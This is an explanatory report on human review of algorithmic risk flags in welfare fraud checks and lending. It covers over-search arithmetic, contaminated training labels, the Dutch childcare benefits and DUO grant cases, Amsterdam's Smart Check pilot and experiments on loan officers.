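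Real checks are not independent. At one extreme, every hit comes from a single fact, such as a wrong address that several databases have copied from one another. Either all of the checks produce a hit or none does, so the chance of any hit stays at 2% however many checks the caseworker makes. Only 19 of the 970 claimants would have a finding against them, but each of those 19 would seem to have 20 pieces of evidence against them when there was only one.

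It is more realistic to assume that some people's files are untidier than others'. Suppose a tenth of the correct files have an 11% chance of a hit on each check and the rest have a 1% chance, so the average is still 2%. After 20 checks, about 247 files have at least one hit, compared with 322 if every file were equally tidy. However, 79 files have two or more, compared with 58, and 64 of those 79 belong to the 97 people with untidy files. When hits cluster in this way, fewer innocent people have a finding against them, but the case against some of them looks stronger. If an agency required two hits before acting, most of the innocent people it caught would be those with untidy files.

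Those people might be claimants with irregular hours, several employers or a recent move. A fraud model may flag them more often for the same reasons, which would make untidy files more common among false flags than among correct claims in general. If untidy files made up 30% of the 970 instead of 10%, 386 files would have at least one hit after 20 checks, more than in the table.

### How spurious findings become training data

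Agencies often train a model on the results of earlier reviews, as DWP did with its advances model. These results serve as labels, from which the model learns what a wrong claim looks like. If some of the findings are spurious, the model learns from false labels.

Suppose that five checks on a flagged file find a fault in 80% of wrong claims, and 20 checks find one in 95%. With five checks, the invented agency would record findings against 144 wrong claims and 93 correct ones, and conclude that 21% of its flags were right. With 20 checks, it would record findings against 171 wrong claims and 322 correct ones, and conclude that 43% were right. The true figure is 16% in both cases. The agency could therefore double its model's recorded precision by having staff run more checks. If it then trained its next model on the results of the 20-check searches, about two-thirds of the claims labelled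 wrong would be correct.

Even a flag that contained no information could appear to work. Suppose the agency flagged correct claims at random, and its staff made 20 checks on each flagged file and five on each of the others. They would find an apparent fault in 33% of the flagged files and 10% of the rest.

The same thing can happen to a group of claimants. If caseworkers make 20 checks on each person who has recently moved and five on everyone else, they will label movers' claims as wrong over three times as often, even if every claim is correct. A model trained on those labels will flag more movers, and caseworkers will then search their files. Testing the model on more of the agency's own results won't reveal the mistake, because those results contain the same kind of false labels.

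Staff at the child protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have noticed a related problem with a model that helps hotline workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The model scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home within two years. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) quotes a worker who observed that the agency's involvement inherently increases this risk, because only the agency can remove children. A removal is a real event, but it is partly a result of the agency's decision to investigate. Past reports about a family also raise the score, and another worker had seen separated parents report each other so often that the model would eventually recommend an investigation whatever the latest report contained. These are workers' impressions, and they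 do not show how many of the model's labels are misleading.

### Whether staff treat flagged files differently

The arithmetic shows what excessive searching would do, but not how often it happens. The best test would be to give caseworkers identical files, tell half of them that a model had flagged the file, and count how many records each group opened and how many faults it reported. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and the most relevant official study relied on what agencies said about their own staff.

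In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) examined how Dutch public bodies use automated risk selection. The researchers, from the firms Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners, sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, got 36 complete responses, and held group discussions with 11. Many of the organisations they interviewed were certain that selecting a file has no effect on how an official handles it, but gave no evidence for this. The researchers ask whether officials who know that a model selected a file might look at it differently or more strictly, and they recommend research on this. They did not observe officials at work, so they did not show that the organisations were wrong.

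The organisations mainly argued that many steps separate the selection from the decision. In the report's example, an inspector receives a selected case, reads the person's inspection history and administrative records, visits the home, and imposes a fine only after establishing a violation. These steps prevent the agency from fining anyone on a score alone, but they don't protect against over-search, because each step gives the inspector another chance to find something that looks wrong.

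A few organisations had taken precautions anyway. Some added randomly chosen people to the list of selected cases. One explained that officials who see only offenders start to think people are inclined to offend. Another, which used a model to offer clients extra help, used a form of blind referral, hiding the scores from its advisers so that they would not prejudge anyone. None reported what difference the precautions made.

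In its 2026 reply, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) agrees that it is important to study how risk selection affects the way staff handle files. The ministry notes that the government's guidance on algorithms now recommends such research, but offers no findings of its own. An agency that tells the public that its flags do not influence its investigators is therefore probably assuming this, unless it has tested it.

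Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours in Allegheny County observing and interviewing nine hotline workers and four supervisors. The tool displayed a score without an explanation, so workers tried to work out what had caused it. One worker attributed a high score for a family with no previous reports to the father's criminal record and the mother's drug use. A supervisor said that when a case seemed "iffy", a high score made it clear that somebody should investigate. Another worker claimed that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then saw this worker decide against an investigation, look at the score, and recommend one, although the score was not high enough to make it mandatory.

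These examples fit the early part of the sequence, in which a worker forms a hypothesis from a flag and begins to see ambiguous facts as worse. But guessing at the reasons for a score, and knowing more about the family, also helped workers to reject scores in the family's favour. In one case, a worker thought a score was high mainly because the model had counted the father's record. The worker knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and saw no other sign of immediate danger. The agency overrode the score. Workers also discounted scores that they thought were due to repeated reports by feuding parents.

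The study provides much less evidence about whether a score lengthens the search. Hotline workers generally gathered the records before they ran the tool, so the score could not have caused that search. The caseworkers who later investigated the family did not see the score. The researchers observed only 21 decisions made with the tool and had no similar decisions made without it to compare them with. Their observations show that a score can change how some workers interpret a file, but not that it makes them open more records.

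### Experiments with detectives and fingerprint examiners

Experiments on criminal investigation test more directly how people search for evidence. Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010), in *Let's find the evidence*, gave participants a case file and asked them to choose further police inquiries. Some inquiries could incriminate the suspect and others could exonerate the suspect. Participants' choices followed their initial view of the suspect's guilt, and they chose incriminating inquiries more often when the crime was more serious or the evidence in the file was stronger.

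This supports the idea that suspicion guides a search, and suggests that a flag will have more influence if the caseworker thinks it is strong evidence. But participants had no general preference for incriminating inquiries, which made up about half of their choices or less in all three studies. A caseworker who behaved like them might look for an innocent explanation about as often as a guilty one. Participants also chose from a list of inquiries, whereas over-search is partly about how long an investigator keeps looking.

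In another experiment, by van den Eeden and colleagues, participants gathered the evidence themselves. ISHI News' *The Effects of Bias on Crime Scene Investigators* appears to describe its design. Before entering a mock crime scene, some participants were told that the victim had been depressed and committed suicide, others that there had been domestic violence and the victim had been murdered, and the rest were told nothing. They then had 30 minutes to collect whatever they thought relevant. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the information affected experienced investigators as much as students, both in how they saw the scene and in what they did there. This is some of the better evidence that what people hear beforehand changes how they search, although a story about a murder is much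 more vivid than a risk score.

Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment tested whether such information changes how people interpret ambiguous evidence. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a criminal and three presumably innocent faces that facial recognition software had supposedly picked out as possible matches. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as most like the criminal, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the one with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom they accused. Of the participants who chose one of the three faces, about a third chose each one.

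In the other task, the researchers replaced the scores with short biographies. Of the participants who accused somebody, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, 23% chose the man who had served in the military, and 26% chose the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime. A note in a benefit file about an earlier sanction might therefore do more harm than the risk score. The comparison between the tasks is uncertain, though, because the faces were white in the first and black in the second. Most participants also failed an attention check.

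Investigators may also give too little weight to an innocent explanation. Rassin (2010), in *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation*, found that police officers, prosecutors and judges thought a piece of evidence equally incriminating whether or not they knew of another possible suspect. A second study did not find this in university students. The caseworker who knows that the £150 could be a loan repayment may, like these professionals, still count it fully against the claimant.

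The study with the most realistic conditions tested fingerprint examiners. When police find a print at a crime scene, software searches a database and gives an examiner a ranked list of candidates. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, sent such lists to 23 qualified examiners, who thought they were doing ordinary casework. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in the main experiment. Most lists did not contain the matching print, and the researchers varied its position in the rest.

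Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list than when it was further down. The researchers had chosen the positions, so this is good evidence that experts examine an item for longer when a computer ranks it first. In a separate experiment, changing the software's numerical scores had no detectable effect.

It is less clear that the ranking caused errors. Examiners wrongly declared a match only 49 times, or 12 times after the researchers excluded clerical slips. These errors clustered near the top of the lists, but the non-matching prints there may also have most resembled the print from the crime scene. Some did occur when the true match was further down the same list. Examiners made about as many mistakes when comparing the true match wherever it appeared on the list, although its position mattered more when they worked quickly.

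Longer comparisons of the true match were also associated with fewer errors. An examiner who spends longer on one pair of prints is studying the same evidence more carefully. Opening more records can still lead a caseworker into error, because each one adds another chance of a misleading hit. Caseworkers could well become more accurate if a flag made them read the relevant bank statement twice.

### When a flag justifies a longer search

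There is a good reason to examine flagged files more closely than others. According to the letter from the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie, risk selection directs limited staff to the files that need attention and spares the public unnecessary checks. This benefit can be large. Staff at the invented agency would have to open about 6,000 randomly chosen files to reach 180 wrong claims, and the other 5,820 files would be correct. Five checks per file would produce about 559 spurious findings. If the staff opened the 1,150 flagged files instead, they would reach the same number of wrong claims with 93 spurious findings after five checks per file, or 322 after 20.

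About 16% of flagged claims are wrong, compared with 1.4% of the others. This is a reason to open flagged files first and also to search them more thoroughly, since an extra hour on a flagged file is more likely to uncover a real fault. The argument for a more thorough search holds as long as the extra checks are relevant to the suspicion and the caseworker takes into account how many checks it took to find something.

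For example, suppose the system reports that a claimant's declared wages do not match tax records, and the caseworker asks for payslips. If payslips show a discrepancy in half of wrong claims and 2% of correct ones, finding one raises the chance that the flagged claim is wrong from 16% to 82%. If the caseworker instead makes 20 miscellaneous checks and finds at least one irregularity, the chance rises only to 35%, on the assumptions used earlier. If the irregularity is an undated form, and undated forms are equally common in correct and wrong claims, the chance stays at 16%. A caseworker who doesn't know why the model flagged a claim will find it hard to choose checks as informative as the payslip check.

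If the invented agency moved from five checks to 20, it would find 27 more wrong claims and make 229 more spurious findings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agency does with a finding. If the caseworker phones the claimant to ask about the £150, a short conversation might clear up most of the spurious findings. If the agency stops the payment first and waits for an appeal, up to 229 more people would lose money they were entitled to.

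## What human review did in benefit fraud checks

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities, who pay childcare benefit, used a risk model to pick out applications. They stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected its application, before an official had established anything. They went on to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents of fraud. This scandal made civil servants wary of algorithms in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third experiment. The record suggests that the rules officials applied were at least as much to blame as their excessive trust in a computer.

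### Childcare benefits: a score without reasons

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Its designers compared correct and incorrect past applications and used several dozen risk factors. An application earned points for each factor it met, and people without Dutch citizenship scored higher. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

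Officials received no explanation of the score, so they had to guess what to look for. They could ask parents for more evidence, and could label them fraudsters even for a small error. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

A reviewer might well over-trust a score under these conditions, but the conditions don't show that officials did. To establish automation bias, researchers would need to know how many families the officials cleared and how they judged similar files that the model had not selected.

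The effect of the rules is much clearer. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received and stop all future payments. The benefit covered up to 96% of childcare costs for poorer families, so they often had the most to repay, and the bill could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. An official who reported a missing signature may have been right about it. Calling the parent a fraudster because of it was unfounded, but recording it as an honest mistake could still have left the family with the same debt, so better reviewers would not have solved that problem.

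The authorities made one important judgement without any human review. If a parent with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and then refused to let the parent repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, they used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

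The authorities also had to show that they recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of fraud detection. That gave them a reason to keep looking and to resolve doubts against the family. This motive makes over-search more plausible, but it is not evidence of how long anyone searched.

Officials also treated large groups of people as suspects without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if all the original suspicions were correct, they applied to only about 2% of the people investigated.

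### The "1x1" box

Another failure happened after the review, when one office passed information to another. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, analyses the affair with a method engineers use to find out how accidents happen in complex systems. Its account of the "1x1" box episode relies on PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), an investigation of the tax administration's fraud register.

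The box was a field in that register, and a tick meant that the person needed further assessment. Some people had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return, and their cases were ticked by default, before any official had assessed them. Staff at the national debt collection centre were misinformed about the box and believed that a tick meant verified fraud, which would have meant that the person had no right to a personal payment plan.

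Staff treated a signal as a fact because, as far as they knew, a colleague had already settled the question of fraud. Their job was to decide how somebody should repay a debt. This looks like automation bias, but they weren't weighing a recommendation against evidence in front of them. A warning about trusting computers would probably have made little difference, but a field labelled "not yet assessed" might have prevented the mistake.

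It is hard to say how many people lost a payment plan only because of the box, since officials could refuse one for other reasons, including the €3,000 rule. The register also made errors hard to trace, because several divisions could add and change signals under different standards, and caseworkers could not easily tell who had added or changed a signal.

The tax administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once somebody was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Until 2019, the administration used data from the list to train and test its risk models, which is the contaminated-label problem described earlier.

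Enbergs and colleagues conclude that being on the list considerably increased both the scrutiny a person received and the chance of an incorrect fraud finding. This is plausible, because under the earlier assumptions about repeated checks, five yearly reviews of five checks each would produce at least one misleading hit in about 40% of innocent files. Their finding is the closest the affair comes to documented over-search, but the extra searching was built into the system. It doesn't show that individual caseworkers examined files more closely than their instructions required.

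### Student grants: how staff widened a disparity

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, worth about €200 more a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to look for students who had only pretended to move out. The profile scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

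The profile was a simple formula with no machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit, gives it as

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3).

R1 depended on the type of education, and R2 on the student's age and distance from the parents' address. R3 depended on discrepancies in the student's recorded age and on how long the student had lived away. R1 was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses and 0.8 for university, so a student on the lowest vocational courses scored 50% more than an otherwise identical university student. Younger students and those registered close to their parents also tended to score higher. DUO had chosen the criteria largely from experience and common sense.

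A DUO employee then went through a regional list, normally from the highest score down, and chose whom to check. The employee knew far more than the officials who reviewed childcare benefits, because the list showed the characteristics behind the score as well as the student's name, sex, date of birth and address. Written instructions told staff to leave out some students, such as couples and residents of student houses, and to pick out others, such as those registered near their parents or in very crowded homes.

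Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that investigators went through students' social media and looked at who else lived at the address. A contractor then visited the home, and DUO decided whether the student had misused the grant. DUO checked about 21,500 students from 2013 to 2022, according to DataGuidance.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses official population statistics to measure disparities at each stage. It compares students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was with students of Dutch origin. A figure of 2.0 in the table means the first group was twice as likely to experience that outcome.

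| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Selection by staff, all students | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selection by staff, students with a high score | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selection by staff, students with a low score | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Selection by staff, students with an unknown score | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The 6.2 figure comes from comparing all grant recipients, so it already includes the effect of the profile. The ratios by score are approximate, because the counts add up to 3,180 selected students in 2014 but the reported total is 2,810. The two years also cover different populations, because from 2015 only vocational students could newly qualify for the grant.

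Staff widened the disparity in 2014. In 2019, the profile was slightly less likely to give students with a non-European background a high score, partly because it put many of them in the "unknown" category when their parents' address was missing. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

Of the students staff selected in 2014, 63% had a non-European background. If staff had picked at random from the profile's highest risk category, the figure would have been about 44%. Staff did use their judgement, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias, and the process became more unequal.

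Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials caused the disparity, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose. The written instructions are one likely explanation. Under them, officials skipped student houses and looked closely at students who lived with family, including some who had done nothing wrong. A student who lives with a brother or an aunt is legally entitled to the larger grant, as DutchNews.nl points out, but DUO treated the arrangement as a potential risk.

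Staff could see students' names, so prejudice may also have played a role. According to a PwC investigation cited in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was already known in 2010, before the risk profile came into use, that staff mainly picked vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch.

The instructions also made staff count the same evidence twice, because living near their parents had already raised students' risk scores and staff then had to look for it again. In 2014, students who lived in the same postcode area as their parents, but at a different address, had 3.7 times the average risk score and 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit. Algorithm Audit takes this gap as a sign that staff selected such students too often. However, a gap could also have appeared if staff had followed the scores exactly, because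 DUO visited only about 1% of recipients and nearly all the visits would have gone to the students with the highest scores.

Despite all this, the process was good at finding misuse. In random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, just under 4% had misused the grant. Among students selected through the profile and by staff, the rate was roughly ten times as high, at 39% in 2014 and 35% in 2019. The figures don't show how much of that difference came from the profile and how much from the staff.

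The home visits also cleared many people. In the later dataset, which gives a slightly higher rate of misuse, 1,570 of the 2,810 students visited in 2014 turned out to be entitled to their grant. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be visited and found entitled.

The same data imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Extra visits explain why DUO recorded more misuse in one group, but not why each visit was more likely to produce a finding. Misuse may have been more common among the students staff selected from that group, or investigators may have been quicker to infer it from the same evidence, and only the latter would be a form of over-search. Algorithm Audit could not tell which was true, because the random samples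 were too small to compare the groups and it could not examine bias in the visits.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Students' formal objections succeeded equally often whatever their background, which would be unlikely if the findings against one group were much weaker. However, DUO decided those objections itself. Students won one in four of the cases that reached court, so some findings did not survive independent scrutiny. Students who go to court are probably not typical, so this figure can't be applied to all of DUO's findings.

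DUO stopped using the profile in 2023. The following year the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare investigations in the Netherlands were intrusive long before anybody scored applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three. In 1984 she learned that a neighbour who worked for the local social service had secretly been recording visits from a male friend. The welfare office cut her benefits based on his observations, and she won in court. Her case, which involved no model, closely resembles that of the invented single parent and the £150.

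Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant. It later had a caseworker screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Investigators would still examine each flagged application before anyone rejected it.

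The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, although it admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective interpretation.

The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators checked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city responded by reweighting past cases in the training data by nationality, which removed most of the gap between Western and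 non-Western applicants.

Before introducing a model, Amsterdam also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. It found that they were biased too, in the opposite direction from the model.

| Who or what flagged the application | Groups with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
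| Reweighted model, in testing | Little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

The last row comes from the live pilot, in which the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, although it had been 20% more accurate than they were in earlier internal tests. The bias had also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

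Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's cooperation, thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Such a difference can greatly reduce the share of flags that are correct. In one set of results for the first model, 60% of the flags on Dutch applicants were correct, but judging by the figures, 47% of the Dutch applicants in that dataset deserved investigation. If only 7% had deserved it and the model had performed the same way, about 11% of its flags would have been correct. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but not necessarily made the model better than the caseworkers.

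The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose 200 of the 1,600 applications were wrongly flagged and equal numbers of men and women had applied. A 22% difference would then mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The city still had good reason to worry, because it had promised a fair system and could not show that this one was fair.

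The two published accounts disagree about whether staff and the model assessed the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the staff's screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The finding that the model was no better than staff is fairly strong if both assessed the same applications. Otherwise, it rests on a comparison with other applications, which may have been easier or harder to judge.

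In both accounts, investigators looked at the flagged cases afterwards, and the city knows about the false flags because investigators found nothing that justified them. Human review caught these errors, but only after innocent applicants had been investigated, possibly with their payments delayed. The pilot gives no direct evidence of automation bias or over-search among the investigators, because nobody tested whether they would have treated the same applications differently without a flag.

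The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It returned to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on that bias, then postponed it several times. Ending the pilot may have been the right decision, but it did not reduce the bias in the caseworkers' screening.

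### Michigan: accusations without a reviewer

Michigan used its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, to accuse claimants of fraud without human involvement, and most of the accusations were wrong. The Pulitzer Center puts the number of people falsely accused at 40,000.

Nobody ran MiDAS with reviewers for comparison, so we can't know how many of these people they would have cleared. But even reviewers who caught only 20% of the false accusations, about the same rate as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, would have spared about 8,000 people. Reviewers working under targets like those in Robodebt might have spared far fewer.

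## What human review does in lending

Because borrowers eventually repay or default, researchers can compare loan officers' decisions with repayment and profit, which is harder with benefit decisions. They have found that people sometimes improve on a model's recommendations, mainly when they have information about the borrower that isn't in the model's data.

### Where a person enters a credit decision

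Lenders that score applications with a model can automate the clear cases, and they often send borderline applications, with scores close to the threshold, to an underwriter. Some lenders instead have an employee review each of the model's recommendations. The employee can override the model by approving an application it would refuse, refusing one it would approve, or changing the amount or the interest rate.

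An analyst who reviews a fraud alert has to judge whether the application is genuine, not whether the applicant can afford the loan. Somebody using a stolen identity may have an excellent credit score, so a lender may check separately for signs of fraud, such as an altered payslip or a phone number that appears on several applications.

When an applicant complains about a decision, a person reviews it. The applicant can also provide new evidence. For example, someone who was refused credit may be able to show that a missed payment on their credit record belongs to somebody else.

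In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But an application can be ambiguous because the lender knows too little about the borrower or because it has a lot of conflicting information. Field studies suggest that people help more when information is missing than when there is a lot to weigh.

### What refusals hide

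A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so it is hard to tell whether its reviewers make good decisions.

Suppose a model would approve 800 applicants, of whom 40 (5%) would default. A reviewer refuses 100 of them. The reviewer has some skill, so 10 of those 100 would have defaulted, twice the usual rate. The lender's default rate falls from 5% to 4.3% (30 out of 700), but the reviewer has also turned away 90 people who would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns £200 and a default costs £1,500, the lender has given up £18,000 in profit to avoid £15,000 in losses. The review still looks like a success in the lender's records, which show the lower default rate but not which of the 100 refused applicants would have repaid.

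Reviewers can also tell which of their mistakes will be noticed. If they approve somebody against the model's advice and the loan goes bad, there is a record of the mistake, but a wrongful refusal leaves no such record. A reviewer whose manager looks only at defaults therefore has a good reason to refuse when in doubt.

The model has a similar blind spot. If it wrongly rates seasonal workers as bad risks and the lender refuses them all, there will be no repayment records to reveal the error. The lender has no labels at all for the people it refused, unlike a benefit agency that searches too hard and trains its next model on false labels.

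Some lenders don't keep records of the applicants they refuse. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that deletes information about refused applicants because of privacy rules. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a Colombian bank, BancaMia, whose credit committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score. Loan officers had already screened out weaker applicants in the field, and the bank discarded the information they had collected about those people. An assessment of human review at BancaMia based only on committee decisions would therefore miss most of the refusals.

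A lender can fill part of the gap in its repayment data by lending to some people it would normally refuse. BancaMia makes very small loans to some borrowers with a high predicted chance of default, to find out whether they repay. Credit records may also show that a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but applicants who found another lender are probably better risks than those who didn't.

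### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, to act as applicants. In a simulated loan, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment turned this into 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to send back to the lender. In a simulated job, each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes.

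The researchers then trained models to predict who would score in the top 30% on each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. For lending, the generic version was right 91.7% of the time and the fair version 84.5%. The researchers acknowledge that these figures may be too high because they had no separate data for a final test.

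In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Half worked in banking and half in human resources, with almost equal numbers from Germany and Italy. For the task, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic version. The researchers warned the group with the generic version that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Both AI groups could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The bankers earned more when the borrower they picked sent back more money.

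The professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, according to EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the study. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair version no more often than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either version, but those with an AI earned no more than those without.

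Even this small influence changed whom the professionals favoured. Without an AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. They lost this preference with the fair AI and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, and the generic AI, which preferred Germans, led to discrimination against Italians. An AI that changes only a few choices in a hundred can therefore produce discrimination if it changes them in the same direction. A high override rate at an agency or bank doesn't prove that its reviewers have removed a model's bias.

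The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But a banker who preferred men would have agreed with that AI more often even without reading its advice, so this pattern alone doesn't show selective adherence. The experiment gives little sign that either AI strengthened people's existing preferences.

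The lending task was very different from real lending. Sending money back was voluntary, so it reflected generosity or trustworthiness more than the ability to repay. The professionals also had no documents and nobody to phone, so they had little chance to add information that the AI lacked. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of a biased recommendation than about how good loan officers are. It does undermine the assumption that human oversight automatically counteracts an AI's bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) finds this assumption in many existing policies.

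In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the whole sample, but their answers suggest that a bank's policies may influence its reviewers at least as much as their own views on fairness.

### When lenders know something the model doesn't

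In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested lenders' discretion in real credit decisions. The lenders were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit.

At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider. It started at the recommended limit, and suppliers could move it up or down to reflect private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw the recommendation as before. Many suppliers in both groups already departed from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones.

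Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their late payments fell 13% more than those of the other suppliers. The improvement came mostly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. Suppliers without the slider did just as well with public companies and with private firms that were on social media.

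One would expect this pattern if the suppliers were using private knowledge. A supplier may visit a customer's premises or know what it plans to order next month. One supplier noted that a customer had promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough" to offer 45 days' credit from the start. That information would be hard to use in a model, but an unreliable customer might also make that kind of promise.

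Discretion seemed to do harm when several suppliers were competing for a customer, since payments got worse for suppliers with the slider. But their total orders also grew more, so these suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets but doesn't separate risk from sales, so the result on competition is less certain than the overall improvement. The experiment was also short, and one of the researchers served on the scoring company's advisory board.

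### Loan officers with the final say

Chen and colleagues studied a more typical arrangement at a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. For about two and a half years, the company had let an AI decide every application, but in mid-2023 it brought loan officers back, partly to reach a wider range of businesses. The AI now recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms, and an officer makes the decision after an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant.

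The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers had approved in 2024, and estimated what each would have earned on the AI's terms.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The officers added about 1,000 yuan of profit per loan on average, which has to cover their pay. Their changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans. Most of the difference between the officers' profits and the AI's came from the amount lent. They lent 27% more than the AI and earned 9% more, so their main contribution may have been a willingness to lend more rather than an ability to pick better borrowers.

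The estimate also assumes that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the terms they actually received. If smaller loans would have led to fewer defaults, the estimate understates the AI's profit, although the AI's higher interest rates could have had the opposite effect. Defaults were rare at this company, which limits the error in either direction.

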